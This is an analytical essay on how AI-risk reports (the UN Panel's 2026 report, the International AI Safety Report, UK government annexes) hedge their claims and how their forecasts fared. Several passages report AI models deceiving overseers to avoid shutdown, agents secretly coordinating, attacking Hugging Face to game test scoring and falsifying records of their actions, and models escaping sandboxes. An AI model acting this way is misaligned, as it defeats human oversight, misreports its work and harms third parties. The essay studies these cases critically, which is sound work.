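The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports no dispute about loss of control, but it does report disputes about elections and the economy. Section 3.5 gives opposing views on whether AI-enabled interference explains recent events in elections. In section 2.7, however, the Panel writes of "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes of candidates, with a single reference and no opposing view. It is fairly easy to document that a fake video circulated before a vote, but much harder to establish how many people would have voted differently without it. The hedge in section 3.5 is therefore justified, and a reader who stopped at section 2.7 would miss it.

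On jobs, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports findings instead of opinions. Section 2.3 contrasts two results: a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, and near-zero effects in Danish data. This is more useful than "economists disagree" because it identifies the workers and the size of the effect. The Panel says this contrast is evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

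That may be right, but the Panel gives an age group only for the American result. Suppose young workers hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation and lose 15% of them. Total employment in the occupation falls by 1.5%, which could look negligible in a study of workers of all ages. The two results might then differ mainly because the researchers counted different age groups, rather than because American and Danish institutions differ.

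The footnote described earlier on forecasts for the American economy (section 3.3) gives the most precise account of a dispute. In it, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that most of the disagreement lies "within scenarios, not between them". In a simplified example, three economists forecast annual economic growth, first assuming slow AI progress and then assuming rapid progress.

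| | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| First economist | 1% | 2% |
| Second economist | 2% | 3% |
| Third economist | 3% | 4% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress raises each forecast by one point, but within either scenario the first and third economists are two points apart. About 73% of the variance (the usual statistical measure of spread) in the table is within scenarios, so most of the disagreement would remain even if the three economists knew exactly how fast AI would progress.

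Suppose instead that all three expected 2% growth with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. An economist who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would forecast 2.3% on average, while one who gave it a 90% chance would forecast 4.7%. Their forecasts would differ because they disagreed about AI, not economics, and the dispute would end once they could see how fast AI was improving.

A finance ministry would need different research in each case. If the disagreement is within scenarios, better forecasts of AI capabilities will do little to settle it, and the ministry should study how quickly firms adopt AI and what happens to displaced workers. The Panel concludes that the dispute is about how labour markets will absorb AI, which is one reasonable explanation, but economists can also disagree about investment or regulation, or imagine different technologies when they read the same description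 of "rapid" progress.

The Delphi study allows a similar but rougher test for the risks nearest to loss of control. The interim edition of the Safety Report gives researchers' differing expectations of how society will respond as one explanation for their disagreement. If that were the main reason, experts who all assumed no additional measures should have given similar answers. But their estimates for dangerous capabilities had a standard deviation of more than 20 points, whereas assuming additional measures lowered the average by only about ten points. So even if experts agreed on what governments would do, they would probably still disagree a great deal about the danger.

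## Do hedges survive the journey from study to report to summary?

A minister rarely reads the study behind a claim about AI. The drafters of a report take a sentence from the study, someone condenses the report into an executive summary, and journalists condense the summary into a story. Qualifiers are easy to cut along the way. Some claims in the UN report and the Safety Report do get firmer, but others gain a hedge, and in a few cases the summary is more cautiously worded than the chapter behind it.

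### Faster measurements and faster discoveries

In a self-driving chemistry lab, software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that agentic AI in these labs has shown "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery". But in sections 2.6 and 3.2, the panel writes that the tenfold gain is in "data throughput". Both sections cite the same 2025 paper by Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues.

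The paper describes a better way of taking measurements. Self-driving labs usually pump chemicals through a narrow channel, wait for the reaction to settle and record one result. Delgado-Licona and colleagues varied the conditions continuously and kept measuring, which produced about ten times as much data. They tested the method on one material, a type of tiny semiconductor crystal. They compared it with other self-driving labs rather than with human chemists, so the gain came mainly from the way the chemicals flowed, not from an AI agent.

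More data doesn't mean proportionally faster discovery. Suppose a project needs ten weeks to take measurements and ten more to check the best candidates. Measuring ten times faster cuts the project from 20 weeks to 11, which makes the whole project less than twice as fast. The summary also omits the Panel's caution in section 2.6 that such gains depend on "task design, benchmarking and human oversight".

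The summary's next sentence adds a hedge. According to section 2.6, AI "can cut" the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. In the summary, it "may have reduced" that work by the same amount. The only reference for the claim is a 2024 article in the *Journal of Dentistry*, so the extra caution does no harm.

A figure about jobs lost much more in the summary. In section 3.3, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that roughly 60% of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary has "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". It omits the country, changes "roughly" to "over", and moves the starting date five years later. The date is probably a slip, since the cited study covers 1940 to 2018. The missing country matters more, because readers could mistake an American finding for a global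 one.

A claim can also become broader between its source and the body of a report. The only reference for the claim that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to write 75% of their new code is a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Readers can tell from "reportedly" that the figure is second-hand, but not that it comes from one company. Other leading developers may well have had similar figures, but a post about Google is weak evidence for that.

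### Three strengths of "accelerating"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the pace of progress in three ways. In the summary, progress is rapid and "in some areas accelerating". The wording is firmest in the introduction (section 1), where measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities", and weakest in the technical chapter (section 3.1), where improvement has not slowed down and is "potentially accelerating".

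"Accelerating" can mean that gains are getting larger or that the growth rate is rising. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, each year's gain is larger than the last, but the growth rate rises only if the doubling time gets shorter. For its firm sentence in section 1, the Panel cites a METR study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers found steady doubling since 2019 and added that the trend may have sped up in 2024. The Panel leaves out their "may" in section 1 but uses "potentially" in section 3.1, which has much the same effect.

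By July 2026 there was more evidence of a speed-up, which the Panel charts in section 3.1. An index combining about 40 benchmarks rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year after. The doubling time on METR's tasks fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024. The chart's headings present both changes without a hedge, next to a sentence that includes the word "potentially".

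"Potentially" seems too weak for what the two measures recorded, though it would suit a forecast that the faster pace will last. "Show" is too strong for a claim about AI capabilities in general, because most of the evidence comes from benchmarks and software tasks. Picking a turning point after seeing the data also carries some risk, since random variation can look like a change of pace, and the two measures' turning points are six months apart. The summary's "in some areas" is probably the most accurate of the three wordings.

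### What METR measured

The Panel's statement that task length has been doubling every four to seven months is also based on METR's study. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had AI agents attempt the same ones. For each AI system, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the time a task took people. The system's time horizon is the task time at which the curve crosses 50%.

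Bengio and colleagues describe the study at the end of section 1.3 of the 2026 edition. It used 170 software and research tasks, ranging from quick bug fixes to new features that take days to build. Success fell quickly as tasks got longer. Systems that completed half of the 2.5-hour tasks completed fewer than a quarter of the four-hour tasks.

The task lengths depend on who is timed. Most of the people METR timed were skilled but new to the particular code. In a separate comparison, METR found that a software project's maintainers fixed problems in it five to 18 times faster than outside contractors did. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a maintainer between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The Panel writes of tasks that take human programmers "days or weeks" without mentioning that the programmers may be new to the project.

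The original estimate of seven months had a 95% confidence interval of roughly five and a half to eight months. Estimates for individual systems are much less certain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 because METR had too few long tasks to be more precise.

In its summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI kept two important qualifiers, attributing the result to "one study" and limiting it to "certain software tasks". But it dropped the success rate, so a reader can't tell that "can accomplish" may mean succeeding half the time.

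"Four to seven months" also looks like a margin of error, but it seems to combine an earlier speed with a more recent one. This makes a big difference to forecasts. A reader who took it as a margin of error might use the middle, 5.5 months, and expect task length to grow about 21-fold in two years. At the latest rate on the Panel's own chart, 4.6 months, it would grow 37-fold, and at four months it would grow 64-fold. (The Panel may have taken "four" from another of METR's estimates, since 4.6 rounds to five.)

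METR's researchers made their long-range forecast conditional on the trend continuing and on the results carrying over to real software work. The Panel kept the first condition and left out the second. Bengio and colleagues kept both in section 1.3, but they wrote in their list of key developments at the front of the edition that agents can "reliably complete" some half-hour tasks. "Reliably" seems too strong for the underlying success rate of 80%.

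### Avoiding shutdown, in the laboratory and "in practice"

The summary of the UN report is more careful than the body about AI systems that resist being shut down. In the summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI places this behaviour "in laboratory settings". The Panel omits that limit in section 2.1, where it writes that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and cites models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" as evidence.

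The best-known evidence came from staged experiments, although "in practice" suggests ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues reproduce part of one experiment in section 2.1.2. Researchers instructed Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be shut down and replaced. In a message supposedly from management, they asked why a copy of the model seemed to be on another server. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it was best to be vague, then replied that it wasn't sure how that could have happened.

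The instruction to defend the goal matters because the model was partly doing as it was told. Bengio and colleagues mention both the instruction and the laboratory setting in their chapter on loss of control. The Panel's summary mentions only the setting, and section 2.1 of the UN report mentions neither. The experiment is still worrying, since a careless or malicious user could give an AI agent a similar instruction, but it doesn't show how often a model would resist shutdown without being told to defend a goal.

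The reference in section 2.1 doesn't fill the gap. It is a survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues, published in May 2024, months before the experiment with Opus 3. Its closest example is probably a simulation of evolution in which digital organisms learned to "play dead" during a test designed to remove those that reproduced too fast. That is a real case of a program evading a safety check, but it is very different from a chatbot lying to its managers.

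Five of the claims discussed so far appear in both the body and the summary of the UN report. The summary's wording is firmer than the body's on two (materials and jobs) and more cautious on two (literature screening and shutdown). On acceleration, it falls between the body's two versions. This mixture is more likely to come from several drafters working quickly from different versions of the text than from an effort to make the summary more alarming or exciting, which would probably have changed all the claims in one direction.

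### "Up to 51%" and "a further 27%"

In section 2.7, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that post-training alone can increase a model's persuasiveness "by up to 51%", and that prompting "can add a further 27%". Post-training is the training that developers give a model after the main stage, and prompting means giving it instructions. The source is a study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in three experiments.

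Both figures are percentages of an effect, not of people. Bengio and colleagues report that conversations in this study moved participants' agreement with a statement by about 12 percentage points. If a model moved agreement by eight points before post-training, a 51% increase would bring that to about 12. A reader who didn't know this might think post-training had changed the minds of half the participants.

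Hackenburg and colleagues reported that post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. In the UN version, "up to" applies only to the first figure, and "a further" makes the second sound like an addition to it. Adding the two gives 78%, and compounding them gives 92%, but the study's summary of its findings supports neither total. The 27% came from comparing a basic prompt with one that told the model to use a lot of facts and evidence. That comparison doesn't show how much the second prompt would add to a model that post-training had already made 51% more persuasive.

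The wording on true and false claims changed even more. In February, Bengio and colleagues listed among their evidence gaps a limited understanding of whether AI can instil true and false beliefs equally well. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI later stated that false claims "proved as persuasive as true ones". New evidence may explain part of the difference, since the Panel cites two articles from December 2025, which came out too late for Bengio and colleagues' Safety Report. But one is a two-page commentary, so the firm wording rests largely on the other.

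The two reports also differ in how far they go beyond the experiments. In section 3.5, the Panel writes that small open-source models can match the persuasiveness of frontier models, which makes AI-driven influence "deployable at scale by virtually anyone". Bengio and colleagues point out that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. They keep their caveats in the executive summary, where they write that AI can match human-written content "in experimental settings" and that its use for manipulation in the real world is "not yet widespread".

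### What the UN report took from the Safety Report

The Panel cites the 2026 edition of the Safety Report for several claims. Two of them closely resemble items in that edition's opening list of key developments.

| Subject | Safety Report, 2026 | UN report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | "gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions" | "gold medal performance on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad" (section 2) |
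| Safety testing | "Most risk management initiatives remain voluntary" | Assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" (section 2.1) |

On mathematics, the UN version's main change is to drop the word "questions". In sections 1.1 and 1.2, Bengio and colleagues say that the systems solved five of the six problems "under competition-like conditions". They add that the systems were specialised for mathematics and that one was an experimental, unreleased OpenAI model. Someone who read only the UN version might think that ordinary chatbots had entered the contest. This is a small loss, because the result was impressive either way.

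On safety testing, the Panel's "goodwill" makes a stronger claim about companies' motives than "voluntary" does. A company may test its products voluntarily because it fears lawsuits or wants to reassure customers, neither of which requires goodwill. But the Panel kept the main exception, which concerns the law. Bengio and colleagues add that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements, and the Panel acknowledges "some legally mandated disclosures" just before its remark about goodwill. It also qualifies that remark with "largely".

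### What the Safety Report's own summary left out

The 2026 edition's executive summary omits the disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control of AI. The disagreement does appear in the box of key information that opens section 2.2.2, so it survived one round of shortening before it was dropped.

In the same box, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts give credence to outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". The executive summary mentions neither outcome. It therefore leaves out the most alarming opinion as well as the sceptical one, so it is hard to argue that the omissions favoured either side.

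A cybersecurity figure changed more seriously. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". This is the DARPA result described earlier. They word it correctly in Section 2.1.3, where they write that the agent identified 77% of the flaws "introduced by the competition organisers", along with some unintentional ones.

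The organisers could calculate a percentage because they knew how many flaws they had planted, but nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. Suppose the organisers planted 100 flaws in software that already had 200 unknown ones, and the agent found 77 of the planted flaws and 20 of the others. It would have found only 32% of all the flaws. The real share could be higher or lower, but the competition didn't measure it.

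### From the summary to the news

In its press release for the UN report, the United Nations (2026) warns that current safeguards "cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities. In section 3.1 of the report, the Panel writes that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace". "Are not" describes a present failure that more money or effort might correct, while "cannot" suggests that nothing would help. The Panel proposes several improvements to testing, so "cannot" goes further than its report.

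Reuters combined two of the Panel's statements when Le Poidevin wrote on 1 July that there were "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". The executive summary makes the much narrower statement that there is no guarantee AI agents will not violate instructions. It mentions "catastrophic outcomes" in a separate sentence, with a "may".

The broader claim came from Bengio, the Panel's co-chair. A fuller account on GDN Online quotes him as saying that "science currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. This was his spoken summary, and the other 39 members had not necessarily agreed to it. The Reuters sentence drops the word "science" and the condition about increasing capabilities, but otherwise stays close to the quotation.

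The same account drops one hedge and adds another. The Panel listed self-improving AI under "possible future" trajectories, but GDN Online reports that the Panel "foresees" it. The Panel also wrote that shortages of energy and good data hamper steady progress, while the news account says only that they "may" constrain growth. Both changes make rapid progress sound more certain. The added "may" does so by weakening an obstacle, which shows that adding a hedge can make the overall message less cautious.

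Something similar happened to Annex A in October 2023. Headlines used "can't rule out" from its sentence about an existential threat, while the stories mentioned lower down that many experts considered such a threat "highly unlikely". The annex puts the two phrases in the same order, so a journalist who followed the text would have written the same story.

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, kept more of the balance in a speech on 26 October. He warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely, but called this unlikely and extreme, said that some experts thought it would never happen, and told people not to lose sleep over it. A headline has room for only about one clause. A headline that used only "highly unlikely" would have been just as close to the annex's wording but would have given readers nearly the opposite impression.

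## Which hedged statements have events borne out?

Annex B is the easiest text to score because the UK government gave its forecasts a deadline and a probability scale, and the deadline has passed. Most statements in the other reports have no deadline, or one that is still years away. For those, readers can only check whether the wording favoured the outcome that later events support.

### Annex B's forecasts to 2025

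The table lists five forecasts that the UK government made in Annex B, with the probability yardstick's range for each. The results are as of the end of 2025, the latest date that "by 2025" could reasonably mean.

| Possible event | Wording | Yardstick range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of development slows | "unlikely" | 25–35% | Borne out: it did not slow |
| Companies release larger, better language models | "almost certainly" | 95–100% | Borne out: they did |
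| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones | "highly unlikely" | 10–20% | Borne out: they did not |
| Generative AI fully automates hacking | "unlikely" | 25–35% | Borne out: it did not |
| Criminals use generative AI to create novel malware | "less likely" | None | Undecidable |

The evidence on pace is good. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, but warns that these measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up elsewhere, but the forecast was only that it would not slow.

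The forecast about larger models was almost certain to come true when the government made it. The leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the size of their models, which makes the forecast harder to check, but OpenAI described GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as its largest model yet.

Open models came closer to the leading closed models than "highly unlikely" might suggest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, but by then OpenAI had shown results from the stronger o3. At the end of 2025 the most capable models overall were still closed.

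On hacking, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people stepping in at a few decision points. That was extensive but not full automation. The forecast would have looked much worse if its deadline had been a year later. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". "Fully automate computer hacking" could mean that AI can carry out a complete attack alone or that it has replaced human hackers altogether, and even then only the first was close.

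The malware forecast can't be scored. "Less likely" is not a yardstick term, and it compares malware with the scams and fraud mentioned in the sentence before it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that someone with little programming skill had used Claude to write ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until they pay) and sold it online. A strict reader would conclude that a criminal had created new malware with AI, but a lenient one would reply that the program used familiar techniques and that AI-assisted fraud was still far more common, which is all that "less likely" requires. If the forecast covered only the 18 months to April 2025, Anthropic's report also came after that period had ended.

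### Why four correct forecasts prove little

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. All four of the forecasts in Annex B that can be scored were correct, but a badly calibrated forecaster could easily have matched that record.

Taking the middle of each range, the government gave its four predictions chances of about 70%, 97.5%, 85% and 70%. If those chances were accurate and the predictions independent, all four would come true about 41% of the time. If the government was overconfident and the real chances were 60%, 90%, 70% and 60%, all four would still come true about 23% of the time. Four correct predictions are therefore less than twice as likely from a well-calibrated forecaster as from this overconfident one. The government could also have been underconfident, since real chances of 95% for each prediction would produce the same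 result 81% of the time.

A researcher would need about 80 independent forecasts to measure a success rate of around 70% to within ten percentage points. Here there were only four, and they were not independent. For example, a much faster pace of development would also have made automated hacking more likely.

They were also all forecasts that things would continue as they were. In October 2023 progress was rapid, companies were releasing ever larger models, open models lagged behind and hacking needed people. A prediction that none of this would change by 2025 would have been as accurate as the UK government's forecasts.

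### Statements about pace

The heading in the main UK paper, that rapid progress was "likely to continue for several years", has held for three years so far. In a late note on o3 in the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that the pace "may remain high or even accelerate". That has held too, although "may" also allowed for a slowdown.

The forecast by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that agents would "soon" manage programming tasks of days or weeks is a better test, because it assumed a doubling time of four to seven months. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, slightly faster than the Panel's range. Twenty-seven hours is more than three working days, so agents could manage tasks lasting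 days within five months, at least at a 50% success rate. At the reported rate, time horizons would reach a 40-hour working week about two months later.

The exact length of the time horizon in hours is less certain than its growth rate. In November 2026 the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one kind of systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. With an error of that size, the newest figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

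The Panel's forecast looks weaker when it comes to whether agents can do such long tasks in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. A projected horizon of 33 hours would then mean about an hour at OpenAI. The ratios are rough because the companies may not count success as METR does, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR's original forecast was conditional on results carrying over to real work, and the Panel left that condition out.

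In February, Bengio and colleagues reported a dispute over whether the gains in mathematics and programming would extend to other work. The tasks that METR added in November are further evidence that this hedge was still justified. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

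Other statements in the 2026 edition were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the existing trend continued, AI could complete tasks lasting several hours with an 80% success rate by 2027. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI reached three hours on this measure in April 2026, two months after the edition came out.

The edition's executive summary also listed problems that need "novel insight" among those AI could not solve. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about such problems in December 2024, and their median predicted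 date was around 2054. The edition's sentence described the systems of early 2026, so these results don't strictly contradict it, but a government that relied on it for planning would have been using outdated information within seven months.

The same edition mentioned forecasters who gave chances of 20% and 8% that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, or three times the earlier average rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to three times, as reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

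Doubling that earlier rate, which was already fast, gives about 31 points a year on the index in the UN report. This is nearly four times the 8.1 recorded before April 2024, and even the low end of METR's interval gives about two and a half times the 8.1. The comparison is loose, because the assessment concerns one company and the pace would have to last for two years, but 8% now looks too low.

### Statements about control

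The Panel published its report on 1 July 2026. A week later, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI began to cooperate in ways nobody had authorised, and on 11 July they attacked Hugging Face.

The fullest outside account of the attack on Hugging Face is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for another way to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in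 roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the company had not instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, and that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the test could measure the full extent of their hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

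This was not a loss of control in the Safety Report's sense, in which people have no clear or practical way to regain control. Most of the activity was over by 13 July, and METR describes the agents as trying to pass a test, not to keep themselves running. The incident fits the European Union's wider definition much better, since OpenAI had lost the ability to direct these agents reliably.

Of the statements on control, events have best borne out an old one, the UK government's list in Annex A of the five characteristics that experts regarded as the riskiest. The agents in the incident showed all of them except self-improvement. They acted autonomously, evaded oversight, cooperated with one another and reasoned about how they were being tested. The UK government also recorded that experts disagreed over whether dangerous abilities could emerge without anyone designing them, and the incident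 supports those who thought this was possible.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had written that there was no guarantee agents would obey instructions and that cases of disobedience were accumulating. A large case of disobedience followed within two weeks. The Panel's remark that "novel risks may arise from interactions between multiple agents" also held up, though it was hedged with "may". Its firmest sentence, that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as agents gain autonomy, is still untested, because one incident can't show how fast a risk is growing.

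Two descriptions in the 2026 edition were out of date within months. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that systems could not work autonomously for long periods, and that models which misbehaved usually failed in basic ways or were caught. By July, hundreds of agents had kept a joint project going for days without their developer noticing. This does not contradict the edition's statement that "current systems" could not cause a loss of control, which referred to the models of February and to a much more severe outcome.

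The incident doesn't settle how likely that outcome is. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it "a major warning shot" in the blog Planned Obsolescence, and thought it might be the last one people get. A sceptic could answer that the safeguards were deliberately low, the tasks were faulty and the damage was limited. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI chose the dates it covered and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

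OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the change of pace to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

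OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes the measures that followed. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses are evidence that containment failed more than once. They are also evidence that people could still stop the work, which they could not do in a real loss of control. The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. In July nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to stop, so a faster switch would not have helped without better monitoring. This supports the Panel's claim that current oversight was inadequate more directly than it supports any claim about whether AI would resist being switched off.

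### Sentences that no event could have refuted

Some sentences have stayed true through all of this because nothing that happened could have made them false.

| Text and wording | What happened | Why the sentence still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Annex A: "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat | Three years without a catastrophe, then the attack on Hugging Face | Neither shows that a future threat is impossible |
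| Annex A: estimates for AGI "range from 2025 to 2070 to never" | 2025 ended with no agreement that AGI had arrived | It reports what people said in 2023 |
| Annex B: synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026 | 2026 arrived | "Could" allows any proportion |
| Interim 2024: experts support slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | Doubling times became shorter | Any speed fits |
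| UN report: self-improving agents in the "long term" | AI began to speed up AI research | The long term has no date |

A forecast can have this problem even when its stated probability is high. The UK government wrote in Annex B that governments will "highly likely not have full insight into private sector progress", which means 80–90% on the yardstick. It is hard to imagine a government with full insight into any industry, so the forecast could hardly fail. A forecast that governments would lack the most important information would have been worth making, and might have proved right. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A government that relied on the published text would have had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

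A forecast can be untestable even without a hedge. The UK government forecast, without any probability word, that risks to political systems would become "as significant as digital risks" by 2025. This can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because nobody has a scale for comparing a fraud with a loss of public trust.

Several of the best-known statements cannot be checked yet. The surveyed researchers gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2035. Annex A reports the frontier laboratories' estimate of five to ten years, which means between 2028 and 2033. The four scenarios in the Safety Report's 2026 edition are for 2030.

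### Caution or boldness?

Where events have shown the assessments to be wrong, it is mostly because AI improved faster than their wording suggested. The 2026 edition's seven-month doubling time was nearly twice as long as the one METR measured in November. Its descriptions of what AI could not do in mathematics and long autonomous work were out of date within months. The clearest exception is the Panel's forecast about tasks that take days or weeks, which seems too bold if it refers to ordinary work.

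Other forecasters also underestimated progress. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Events that those leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. In Annex A, the UK government warned that commercial interests were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said. The warning was sensible, but readers who used it to dismiss the companies' forecasts would have ignored some of the most accurate ones available.

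Bold forecasts did go wrong, by measurable amounts. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, describes a very fast route to superhuman AI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own work and found that progress on its quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75%. They could measure the gap because the scenario made numerical predictions. Cotra also gave numbers in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, with a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 and a range from 15 to 40. A new model reached about 12 hours so early in the year that she thought her forecast was too low. The 27 hours measured in November, on a revised set of tasks, is close to her median.

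The official reports lack bold errors partly because of how they are worded. They mostly use "could" when they discuss the future, and a sentence worded that way can hardly overestimate AI. When they discuss the present, they often state plainly that AI cannot do something, and such a statement becomes wrong as soon as a system does it. Their visible errors were therefore always likely to be underestimates.

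Being cautious about a claim is different from being cautious about a danger. In February 2026 it was scientifically careful to write that AI systems could not work alone for long, because the published tests supported it. But for a regulator deciding how closely to watch those systems, it would have been more careful to assume that they soon could.

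## Did the wording change because of new evidence, new authors or a new institution?

Evidence, authors and institutions all changed between October 2023 and July 2026, so comparing the first text with the last can't show which of them changed the wording. Comparing texts that had some of these in common is more useful. One such pair comes from the Government Office for Science, which researched Annex A. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updates a set of scenarios that the office drew up soon after the annex.

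| Texts compared | Roughly the same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023–24 and 2026 | Institution; method of the two scenario sets | Evidence, staff, outside experts |
| Safety Report, three editions | Chair and rules | Evidence; in 2026 also lead writers and scope |
| Safety Report and UN report, 2026 | Bengio's leadership, much of the evidence | Institution, co-authors, length, subject |
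| UN report and its co-chairs' own statements | Date, evidence, two of the people | Whether 38 other members had a say |

### The same office in 2023 and 2026

One of the seven key findings in the 2026 scenarios is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In Annex A, the office had found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat and immediately added that many experts thought it highly unlikely.

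The 2026 claim is hardly stronger by itself, since it is qualified by "could", "potentially even" and a condition, and the Government Office for Science declines to estimate how likely any of its scenarios is. But the existential threat is now in the heading of a key finding, and the sceptics are no longer mentioned. Of the five scenarios in the Office's outlook to 2040, only the most extreme mentions an existential threat.

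Annex A was a discussion paper, so the older scenarios are a fairer comparison. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024, although the government held it back until April 2025. It draws on the same evidence and experts as Annex A, and it also reports that many experts think existential risks have a "very low likelihood". Its key findings don't mention such risks, only that "New risks could also emerge". So the wording did become more alarming between two documents of the same kind.

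Annex A attached conditions to its forecast that further progress was "almost certain". The 2026 scenarios say flatly that capabilities "will continue to increase", and a heading in the January 2024 scenarios had already said that frontier models "will continue to get more capable". Annex A and the January 2024 scenarios are different kinds of document, but they came from the same office within about three months of each other.

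The phrase "without government intervention" also partly reflects the method. Both sets of scenarios leave out any new UK policy so that officials can test their own ideas against them. They can illustrate what might happen if the UK did nothing, but they aren't evidence that intervention would prevent it. In January 2024 the office attributed the case for action to "most experts we spoke to", but by 2026 it was presenting the case as its own view.

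An annex to the 2026 scenarios pairs each one with its nearest predecessor. Both sets score their scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| January 2024 | Capability | Safety | June 2026 | Capability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | Slow Burn | 1 | 4 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Open Frontier | 1 | 2 |
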